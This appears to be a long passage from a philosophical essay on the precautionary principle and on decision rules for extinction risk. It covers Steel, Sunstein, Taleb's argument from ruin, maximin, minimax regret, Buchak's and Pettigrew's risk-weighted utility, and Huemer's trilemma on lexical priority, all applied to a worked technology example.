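Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, leaves the harm and the standard of evidence open at the start. He first requires decision-makers to avoid any decision method that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them. Cost-benefit analysis fails this test when it can't start without numerical probabilities. Decision-makers then choose a level of safety and look for the weakest standard of evidence they can apply without contradicting themselves.

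Two further requirements make up what Steel calls *proportionality*. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Steel illustrates consistency with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States officially presented the invasion as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction, as Vlek notes in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*. If the mere possibility of mass deaths justifies invading, it also justifies not invading, since a war may cause them too. Supporters of the war would have needed a stricter standard of evidence, one that the threat from the weapons met and the dangers of war did not.

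The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the best-known critics of precaution, but he defends it for catastrophes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He wants regulators to count the full expected loss from an improbable disaster, including the resulting panic and economic disruption, because people tend to neglect such risks. He would also let regulators pay somewhat more than the expected loss for a margin of safety, as a homeowner does when buying insurance. If they can't assign probabilities, they may concentrate on eliminating the worst case, provided doing so isn't too costly and doesn't create comparable dangers.

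| Principle | Trigger | Role of probability | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner | A realistic outcome that nobody could accept | Applies only if probabilities are unknown or very unreliable | People must care little about the gains they give up |
| Shue | Massive losses through a known mechanism whose conditions are building up | Irrelevant above a minimum likelihood | Costs must not be excessive |
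| Steel | A harm and a standard of evidence chosen for the case | Useful if available, but its absence must not delay action | The cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test |
| Sunstein | A catastrophic worst case | Determines the expected loss where known | Roughly the expected loss plus a margin of safety |

Every version in the table limits how much may be given up to avoid catastrophe, so none amounts to Jonas's prohibition. Sunstein's is the closest to expected-value reasoning, and when probabilities are known, it differs mainly in its margin of safety.

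### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, made a more uncompromising case with four co-authors in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle and genetically modified organisms. They compared humanity to a gambler who can't return to the table after losing everything. The gambler will probably survive risking ruin once, but will eventually be ruined if he keeps taking the same risk. They would apply the precautionary principle only to harms that could spread through the whole system and never be undone. They therefore wanted strict limits on genetically modified crops, which reproduce and spread, but thought the dangers of nuclear power were more local and better understood.

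The arithmetic is simple. If the risk of extinction is one in 10,000 every year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

A risk that hardly anyone would notice in a single year is therefore more likely than not to end humanity over that period.

Expected-value reasoning already accounts for the danger that Taleb describes, if people do the calculation properly. Suppose humanity could otherwise last 10,000 more years, and a technology makes this year 10% better but carries a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction. The gain is a tenth of a year. The expected loss is one in 10,000 of 10,000 years, or one year, so the technology isn't worth using even once. An analyst who counted only the current year's deaths and losses would approve it every year, and the risk would build up as Taleb describes. Heavy discounting causes a similar mistake. At a pure time preference of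 1.5% a year, the whole future counts as only about 67 years, and the expected loss falls to less than a hundredth of a year.

Economists can also account for irreversibility through *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. Suppose that in the worked case *p* is either 0 or 16%, with equal probability. Developing now has an expected value of 101.2, slightly better than the present course. If the society can first find out which figure is right, it will develop only if the technology is safe, and the expected value rises to 105. Waiting is therefore better in expectation unless the delay itself reduces expected value by more than 3.8. Option value can also be a reason to act quickly. As the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke point out, a government that delays cutting emissions also makes an irreversible choice, because the gases stay in the air for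 a century or more.

Expected value doesn't capture the belief that nobody should follow a course that leads almost certainly to extinction. If each technology in a long series has a 1% risk of killing everyone and otherwise makes the whole future 10% better than before, each raises expected value by 8.9%, so someone who maximises expected value will accept them all. After 500 technologies, humanity has about a 0.7% chance of still being alive, in a world of enormous value. Taleb and his co-authors would reject the series because they treat the harm of ruin as effectively infinite. A person can also reject it by holding that welfare has an upper limit, as it does in Jones's model when η is above 1, because later improvements then become too small to justify the risk.

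The argument from ruin is weaker against a gamble that people will take only once, or a danger that they are bringing under control. If a yearly risk of one in 10,000 falls by 1% each year, humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving it indefinitely. The argument also applies to a society that refuses every dangerous technology. That society still faces a small risk every year from asteroids and natural pandemics, and some of the technologies it refused might have reduced that risk.

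### Does precaution forbid everything?

Manson attacks what he calls the *catastrophe principle*, which requires people to prevent any activity that might, for all they know, lead to catastrophe. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he compares it to Pascal's wager on God. Critics of the wager reply that God might punish people who believe only to be safe. Similarly, banning a technology might lead to catastrophe in some way nobody has thought of. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an activity, the principle rules out both the technology and the ban.

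Sunstein makes the same objection to strong precautionary principles in environmental policy. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule that requires action against every possible health risk also forbids that action. A weak rule, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, avoids this contradiction, but Sunstein thinks it is trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution.

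Shue's requirement of a well-understood mechanism is a good answer to Manson. We can explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet, but nobody can describe how a tax on coal would wipe out humanity, so the fear of the tax doesn't cancel out the fear of warming. Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help when the precaution has harmful effects that meet the same standard, so Shue's answer works only when the precaution has no such effects.

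Steel rejects two other replies. Per Sandin suggested that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, doctors who prescribe antibiotics before surgery are guarding against infection, so the growth of resistant bacteria isn't relevant to whether they are being cautious. Steel answers that doctors still have no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding what to prescribe. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government that bans a chemical is also acting, so this distinction would count against many regulations that precaution is supposed to justify.

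His own reply is the consistency requirement. If a version of the principle condemns both options, decision-makers must raise the standard of evidence until it condemns only one. This prevents contradictions but can leave them without advice. If the evidence of an extinction risk is equally strong for both options, no standard will condemn only one, and decision-makers have to compare the sizes of the risks, as they would under expected value.

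Defenders of precaution also say that such balanced cases are rare. The economist Alan Randall accuses Sunstein of attacking a principle that hardly anyone holds, since most versions cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, or only mild measures such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Long delays over real dangers, such as asbestos, had done much more harm. This record is a good answer to the charge that the Rio wording is trivial, because people did use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. But we can learn little from it about technologies that could cause extinction, since nobody would survive to record such a failure.

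Gardiner's conditions avoid the contradiction more neatly, but Steel thinks they make the choice too easy. Under almost any sensible rule, people would take a precaution that prevents a catastrophe and requires them to give up little they care about. The principle then gives them no guidance when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or may not work.

### Is precaution incoherent?

Martin Peterson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in 2006 that a precautionary principle can't serve as a rule for choosing between actions, even one limited to catastrophes. He proved that four conditions can't all hold. He assumed that people can rank outcomes by likelihood but can't give exact probabilities, and he called any outcome beyond the harm threshold "fatal". Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the conditions, which are roughly as follows.

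- *Precaution.* If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that neither likelihood is negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
- *Archimedes.* If a worse ordinary outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
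- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- *Total order.* People can rank all the acts, and their preferences are transitive.

The conflict between precaution and Archimedes is the easiest to see. Archimedes implies that an act more likely to end in catastrophe can be just as good as a safer act, because its ordinary outcomes are better. Precaution requires people to prefer the safer act if the difference in likelihood is large enough.

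Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson's conditions apply only if people can list every possible outcome. Some of the best arguments for precaution come from harms that nobody had listed, such as the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators. He also rejects Archimedes, a non-standard axiom that Peterson introduced for this proof. People who believe in precaution think that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for, so they have no reason to accept it. Finally, he argues that Peterson has misstated the principle. Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act, so it could favour an act with three separate 1% risks of catastrophe over one with a single 2% risk.

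The most important reply concerns Archimedes, a condition that plays much the same role as continuity, the axiom that Jonas's prohibition violates. But someone who rejects Archimedes altogether, perhaps by giving catastrophes lexical priority, gives up the trade-offs that were supposed to make precaution more moderate than Jonas's prohibition.

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) examines whether defenders of the principle can keep some trade-offs. He proves that the two ways he considers natural each conflict with another attractive condition, given a weak version of the Archimedes condition and a technical assumption.

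Defenders might ignore small *differences* in risk. Suppose they ignore any difference below one percentage point, and consider three technologies with extinction risks of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, where each riskier one brings larger benefits. They will prefer the 1.5% technology to the 1% one, and the 2% technology to the 1.5% one, because each difference in risk is too small to count and the riskier technology brings larger benefits. But the difference between 1% and 2% does count, so they will prefer the 1% technology to the 2% one. Their preferences are therefore cyclic, like those of the collector who paid to end up with the original item.

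Alternatively, they might ignore any *total* risk below some threshold. This keeps preferences transitive but violates a condition that Stefánsson calls *sub-alternative dominance*, under which the ranking of whole policies should reflect the ranking of their parts. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and three chemicals each carry a risk of 0.4 in a million. A regulator would approve each chemical on its own but reject all three together, even if they don't interact. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess every product and policy at once, including those nobody has invented yet.

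These results apply only when people make at least some comparisons of likelihood, so they don't cover complete ignorance. They also don't affect principles for gathering evidence or choosing a method, such as Steel's rule against paralysis. Stefánsson reports that Steel accepts the proofs and treats them as a list of conditions that a believer in precaution must reject. But uncertainty may protect precautionary principles less than Boyer-Kassem hoped, because *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases in which probabilities are deeply uncertain or people can't compare the values at stake.

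Circular preferences are a serious fault in a decision rule, so a threshold on total risk seems better. For extinction, the threshold also has some support from the argument from ruin, which shows why people should add up separate risks. But new technologies arrive one at a time, and a regulator who approves them in that order might use up most of the permitted risk on two minor solvents and then have to refuse a vaccine.

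## Decision rules for when probabilities are unknown

A regulator needs a probability for each extinction risk to add them up, and may not have one for a new technology. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. To test them on the worked case, suppose that nobody knows *p*, but the evidence places it between 0.1% and 20%. The present course is still safe and worth 100. Developing has an expected value of 109.89 if *p* is 0.1% and 88 if it is 20%.

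### Ignorance and ranges of probability

Decision theorists say people choose "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when they know only some of them or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers reserve "ignorance" for cases with no information about probability. A forecaster who knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4 is uncertain but not ignorant, and has enough information to turn down an even-money bet on rain.

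*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a finer scale proposed by W. E. Walker and colleagues. Just below known statistics, people can list the possible outcomes but don't understand the causes well enough to give any of them a probability. Further down, the science behind the list is itself weak, and at the bottom people don't know what they are missing. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level near the top for evidence that supports a range of probabilities. Philosophers often picture such a range as a committee whose members each hold one definite opinion. In the worked case, one member believes that *p* is 0.1%, another that it is 20%, and others hold every figure in between.

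Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities can compare only the outcomes, but someone who has a range for them can also calculate an expected value for each probability in that range.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which people can have about almost anything. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises an argument by the philosopher Dominic Roser that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. He argues that policymakers nearly always have some probability, and that they should use the best one available even if it is poorly supported. Roser still thinks precaution is appropriate, even when people have probabilities. John Broome, another philosopher, similarly tells governments dealing with climate change to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

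A society still has to accept or refuse the technology even if it declines to estimate *p*. If it cares only about expected value and refuses, it is acting as if *p* were at least 1/11.

But the best estimate may depend on an arbitrary choice about how to spread belief over the possible values of *p*. An analyst who treats every value between 0.1% and 20% as equally likely will get an average of about 10%. Developing is then worth 98.9, and the society should refuse. Another analyst with the same evidence, unsure even of the order of magnitude, might think *p* as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. Spreading belief this way over the whole range gives an average of about 3.8%, so developing is worth 105.9 and the society should go ahead. Mogensen and Thorstad see this fragility as the main reason to look beyond best guesses, since the best policy on one estimate may have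 catastrophic expected results on others that the evidence also allows.

### Maximin and Harsanyi's objection

Maximin, which Stephen Gardiner defended for a limited set of cases, compares only the worst outcome of each option. The worst outcome of developing is extinction, with a value of 0, and the present course guarantees 100, so the society refuses. Because the comparison does not include *p*, the society would also refuse if *p* were one in a trillion, just as it would under the lexical duty.

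The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why few people accept maximin as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, people must take the first option, even if they know the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, in a 1975 critique of John Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker with a terrible job who could have an excellent one in Chicago if he flew there at once. The worst result of going is death in a plane crash, so a person who follows maximin must stay in New York. By the same reasoning, people could not cross a road to meet a friend.

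Defenders reply by restricting the rule. Gardiner's conditions exclude Harsanyi's case because the traveller can look up the crash statistics and cares a great deal about the better job.

This answers Harsanyi's example, but the restriction can make the society's decision change abruptly in other cases. Suppose physicists know that *p* is 1%, so the society develops the technology under ordinary expected value. They then find a flaw in their data and can say only that *p* is no higher than 2%. If that makes their estimate too unreliable to use, the society must apply maximin and refuse, even though developing would be worth at least 107.8. The decision therefore depends on when an estimate becomes too unreliable, and Roser's argument suggests that people will rarely find a sharp line.

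### Maxmin expected utility

A less extreme rule applies the same caution to expected values instead of outcomes. Under *maxmin expected utility*, people calculate each option's expected value at every probability the evidence allows, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its mathematical foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*.

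Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest possible expected value, fits a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, each either red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mixture in the other. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this. Avoiding that urn when betting on red implies that red has less than a 50% chance there, and avoiding it when betting on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Maxmin expected utility favours the known urn because a bet with a prize of 100 is worth 50 there, while at the other urn its expected value could be as low as 0.

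Gilboa and Schmeidler kept completeness, transitivity and continuity but weakened independence. Their version requires a person's preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third, but only if the third option gives the same outcome whatever happens.

The unknown urn shows why. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between betting on red and betting on black has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Either bet alone could be worth nothing, but the coin toss combines them into one that is certainly worth 50. A fixed payment offers no such protection, so adding one shouldn't change anyone's ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume *uncertainty aversion*, which means that people who find two options equally good never consider a mixture of them worse.

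In the worked case, the lowest expected value of developing is 88, so the society refuses. But the refusal isn't absolute, because Gilboa and Schmeidler kept the continuity axiom. If new evidence lowered the top of the probability range to 5%, the lowest expected value would rise to 104.5 and the society would develop. It would do so whenever the whole range lay below 1/11, so this rule is much less strict than Jonas's absolute duty.

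### The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case as well. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, developing scores

88*w* + 109.89(1 − *w*) = 109.89 − 21.89*w*.

The Hurwicz score exceeds 100 only when *w* is below about 0.45, so someone who weights the two cases equally will refuse. In this example, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a probability, because a weight of 0.45 gives the same score as a best estimate of 1/11. Hurwicz's rule therefore adds little here to the Bayesian's advice.

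Mogensen and Thorstad object that both Hurwicz's rule and maxmin expected utility ignore cases between the best and the worst. They imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work as the textbooks describe and equally badly if markets fail severely. One policy does much better under moderate failures, which seems a good reason to prefer it, but neither rule counts that advantage.

Under *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's *regret* is the gap between its value and that of the best option in the same circumstances. The largest regret from developing is 12, which occurs if *p* is 20%. The largest regret from keeping to the present course is 9.89, which occurs if *p* is 0.1%. The society therefore refuses to develop. If the range went up to only 18%, the largest regret from developing would fall to 9.8 and the society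 would go ahead.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a dying lake to show how minimax regret can conflict with maximin. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or be useless. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5. The worst result of adding it is a loss of 17, against 12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But adding it can be at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can be 7 worse than adding it, so minimax regret favours adding it. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret for precaution because it takes account of forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

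A serious fault of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the society could also run a crash programme, worth 130 if it succeeds but with five times the risk of extinction. If *p* is 20%, this programme is certain to kill everyone, so its largest regret is 100 and the society rejects it. But if *p* is 0.1%, the programme is worth 129.35, which raises the regret from keeping the present course to 29.35 and the largest regret from ordinary development to only 19.46. The society now develops the technology, although it has learned nothing new about the two original options.

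### Robust satisficing

To *satisfice* is to look for something good enough instead of the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines *robust satisficing* as deciding what would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recommend a version of this for long-term policy. In a 2000 study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated each policy across many possible futures, drawn from 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the climate and the economy, and measured how far it fell short of the best policy in each future. The combination could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technologies became more productive at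 larger scale or people could learn about them by using them.

In the worked case, the society's choice depends on the expected value it counts as good enough. If the standard is 90, the present course always qualifies and developing qualifies only when *p* is at most 18.2%, so the society refuses. If the standard is 105, the present course never qualifies and developing sometimes does, so the society goes ahead. If the standard is 85, both options qualify at every value of *p* considered. Setting the standard above 100 means deciding that present life isn't good enough, which Jonas would deny.

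The table compares the rules with a second range, in which better evidence has ruled out any *p* above 5%.

| Rule | *p* between 0.1% and 20% | *p* between 0.1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over outcomes | Present course | Present course |
| Maxmin expected utility | Present course | Develop |
| Hurwicz | Develop if the weight on the worst case is below 0.45 | Develop |
| Minimax regret | Present course | Develop |
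| Robust satisficing, 90 is good enough | Present course | Both qualify throughout |
| Robust satisficing, 105 is good enough | Develop | Develop |

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing relies on hidden probabilities. To say that one option works in *more* circumstances than another, people need a way to measure how much of the range each covers. Developing has the higher expected value across 45% of the range if every percentage point counts equally, but across about 85% if every tenfold increase counts equally. These measures look much like the two analysts' probabilities. And if people have probabilities for the different values of *p*, they can use them to average those values into a single estimate, which a Bayesian would tell them to use.

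One possible answer is that the evidence may support nothing more precise than the range itself. The committee's members would then not be rival guesses at a true probability, and the size of any part of the range would have nothing to do with how likely that part is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because Lempert and his colleagues often describe the probabilities as unknown, as if there were a correct figure to find. The worked case has the same problem because it treats *p* as an unknown fact.

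They then use an analogy with elections to explain why people should look for a satisfactory option instead of the one that is best across most of the range. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot, each may get 30% of the vote, and the tax would win with 40%. Under *approval voting*, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. Robust satisficing similarly counts every probability at which an option is good enough. This matters because analysts can divide one policy into as many versions as they like.

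The protection works only if "good enough" means a fixed standard. RAND's researchers usually define it as low regret, so an extra option can change the result, as the crash programme did. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but in that case no one would have any regret in the technical sense.

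Their support for the rule remains tentative. They point out that other voting systems might be better than approval voting, and that nobody has yet observed how decisions made this way turn out long term.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

People can also be cautious when they know the probabilities exactly. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, lets them give extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates it with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who values every new species equally. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an expected total of 50. Choosing the 49 seems reasonable, even though its expected value is lower.

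Buchak's calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the value is

*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *R*(*x*) is *x*, this is ordinary expected value. For a cautious person, *R*(*x*) might be *x*^1.5. An even chance then counts as about 0.35, so Sheila would take a guaranteed 36 species over the gamble on 100.

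In the worked case with a known *p*, such a person values developing at 110 × (1 − *p*)^1.5 and will go ahead if *p* is below about 6.2%, compared with 9.1% under ordinary expected value. Lowering the limit to the three in a million that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton would require an exponent of about 32,000. A person that cautious would value a 99.9% chance of a prize at less than a trillionth of the prize. Ordinary risk aversion therefore lowers the acceptable chance of extinction, but not nearly enough to amount to a prohibition.

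### Pettigrew: when caution favours extinction

All these calculations treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Richard Pettigrew considers what happens if some futures are worse than extinction. He measures the value of a future by the pleasure and pain in it, counting a year of extraordinary happiness as 1 and a year of equally intense suffering as −1. He then compares four possible futures.

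| Future | Value | Probability at present |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which painlessly raises it by the same amount. Either donation changes the chances of the other three futures in proportion to how likely each already is. The Happy Future Fund is clearly better under expected value. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, so making both slightly more likely adds the equivalent of about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life.

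The result reverses for someone whose *R*(*x*) is *x*^1.5. The weight on the best future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the worst rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The worst future now has almost five times the weight of the best, so this moderately cautious person should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to donors who don't mind risk. Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds that too strong, but agrees that cautious people should get extra weight when a choice might harm them. He imagines a mountaineer who is roped to seven others and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, and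 he thinks she should turn back. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, a donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

The argument depends on several of Pettigrew's assumptions. Raising the value of the happy future can change the result, but raising the chance of extinction, to any level, does not. If art and knowledge made that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasure alone, the person in the example would support the Happy Future Fund. With the slightly more cautious exponent of 1.6, even eight times as valuable would not be enough. The result also depends on whether the charities can improve the future as well as change the chance that there is one. Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to conclude that the moral assumptions must contain a mistake, and he is undecided.

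*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply published in *The Monist*, questions the appeal to other people's caution. Our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there is no settled group of future people whose attitudes we could follow. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* makes the related objection that nobody has found a way of combining people's attitudes that works when the population depends on the choice. The *Monist* reply also argues that even very cautious people might do better to reduce the risk of a miserable future directly than to end humanity early. This seems right as practical advice, though it wouldn't help if extinction were the only way to reduce that risk.

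Jonas would reject the Quiet End Foundation however cautious he was, because he thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. Caution is a way of dealing with uncertainty by avoiding whatever one considers worst, whereas giving priority to human existence is a view about what matters most. The two lead to the same choice in the worked case only because extinction is the worst outcome in it. If people could choose between certain, painless extinction and a future with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting misery, maximin would require extinction, which Jonas would forbid.

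## Whether an absolute priority works when nothing is certain

A duty to put humanity's existence first is easy to follow when one option is certainly safe, as the present course is in the worked case, but no real option is certainly safe. A government that refuses a dangerous technology still faces asteroids and pandemics, and nobody can prove that a new vaccine or telescope has no chance of leading to human extinction. Anyone who accepts the duty therefore has to decide what it requires when extinction is merely possible.

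### Huemer's trilemma

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute moral rules in 2006. They imagined a skier who is about to cause the deaths of several people, and someone who could save them by killing the skier. Suppose it is always wrong to kill a person who threatens others by accident, but not a person who does so on purpose. The rescuer can't be sure whether the skier is acting on purpose, and needs to know how likely that must be for the killing to be permissible.

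In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that the same difficulty affects every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He thinks someone who holds such a view can answer in three ways, which are applied to extinction below.

- *Any probability above zero counts.* People must then refuse every act that might cause extinction, however small the chance, and that covers almost everything they could do. Huemer makes the point with promises. Nobody can be certain of not having promised, long ago, to refrain from whatever they are about to do, so an absolute ban on possible promise-breaking forbids every act.
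- *Only certainty counts.* The duty then never applies, because nobody is ever completely certain that a technology will kill everyone. A society could accept a 99% chance of extinction if the benefit were large enough.
- *Any probability above a limit counts.* People may run a risk below the limit for a good enough reason, and must refuse a risk above it whatever the reason. This sounds sensible, but it permits acts one at a time that it forbids together.

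Suppose the limit is one in a million, and 1,000 independent projects each carry a 0.9 in a million chance of causing extinction. Every project passes. The chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

1 − (1 − 0.0000009)^1,000 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09%, which is 900 times the limit. The society may carry out each project but not all of them. Stefánsson's three chemicals raised the same difficulty for a regulator.

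Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. A bomb disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This case doesn't violate the principle, because cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. The 1,000 projects don't interact in this way, since none makes any other more dangerous.

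One reply is that people should apply the limit to everything they do, not to each act separately. Huemer tests this on an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, the combined risk from millions of trials will almost certainly exceed the limit. He also asks whose acts count. If a jury must include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If jurors count only their own risks, one member of a jury may need to be 95% sure of guilt while another, who accepted some risk in an earlier trial, needs to be 99% sure.

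Applying the limit to everyone's acts together makes more sense for extinction than for trials, because every project endangers the same humanity. If 190 countries each kept their risk just below one in a million, the total risk would be about 0.02%. But then the limit can rule out one country's project today because of another country's project last year, and people would have to agree on how to share the permitted risk.

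Huemer considers a different limit, on the risk that any one *person* may bear. This works fairly well for criminal courts, which are certain to punish some innocent people but are unlikely to punish any particular one. But it has absurd results elsewhere. With a limit of 10% per person, a soldier would not be allowed to end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He would be allowed to end it by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying that city with a million innocent people inside, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%. For extinction, a limit per person doesn't solve the original problem, because each of the 1,000 projects threatens everybody and so each person bears the full 0.09%.

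A defender might also restrict the duty to what people intend, since they can be surer of their aims than of the results. Huemer argues that uncertainty returns when a rule forbids intentional harm to the innocent, because people may not know who is innocent. A rule against intentionally ending humanity avoids that problem, but it is nearly useless because it doesn't cover accidents, such as the ignition of the atmosphere that the physicists feared.

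Huemer's own solution gives every moral reason a finite weight. If certain extinction gives people a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of extinction gives them a reason of weight *p* × *W*. The weight can be enormous, so that only extreme benefits outweigh it. This has the structure of expected value, so the duty is no longer absolute.

### The lexical utility model

In 2021, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches developed another response, a model in which any probability of catastrophe counts but acts are ranked instead of forbidden. Stefánsson (2024) describes the model in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Every outcome gets two numbers. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and the second is an ordinary measure of costs and benefits. Decision-makers calculate the expected value of each number and choose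 the act with the higher first value, using the second only to break exact ties.

If an act has a 1% chance of catastrophe, its first result is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.01. The first result is always minus the probability of catastrophe, so maximising it means minimising that probability.

The table adds two options to the worked case. The present course itself carries a 2% risk, while a ban on most technology leaves a 0.5% risk and a poor world worth 20.

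| Option | First expected utility | Second expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Present course, certainly safe | 0 | 100 |
| Ban most technology, 0.5% risk | −0.005 | 19.9 |
| Develop, 1% risk | −0.01 | 108.9 |
| Present course, 2% risk | −0.02 | 98 |

The options are listed in order of preference. If the present course is certainly safe, it ranks first. If it carries a 2% risk, the ban is better than developing the technology, which is better than keeping to the present course, even though the ban would take away four-fifths of what the society has.

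The model satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility except continuity, which it violates just as Jonas's prohibition does. Like other lexical rankings, it is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence. For example, if two acts with a 1% and a 2% chance of extinction are each mixed equally with a third act that has a 10% chance, the mixtures have a 5.5% and a 6% chance, so the one containing the safer act is still safer. If the first two acts had tied on extinction, the mixtures would tie as well and would be ranked by the second number, as before.

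The model also improves on treating extinction as an infinite loss. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines for a fatal disease. All three would cure it, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. If death is infinitely bad, each medicine has an expected value of minus infinity, however small the chance of death, so the doctor could choose any of them. Similarly, if extinction is infinitely bad and every course of action carries some risk of it, all courses are equally good. Under the lexical model, the safest medicine and the safest course are best.

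A lexical priority avoids the worst result in Huemer's trilemma, in which no act is permissible. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, explains that a lexical priority only compares the available acts with one another, so at least one of them is always permissible. Some absolute rules instead forbid a kind of act whatever the alternatives are, and he agrees that Jackson and Michael Smith's argument succeeds against those.

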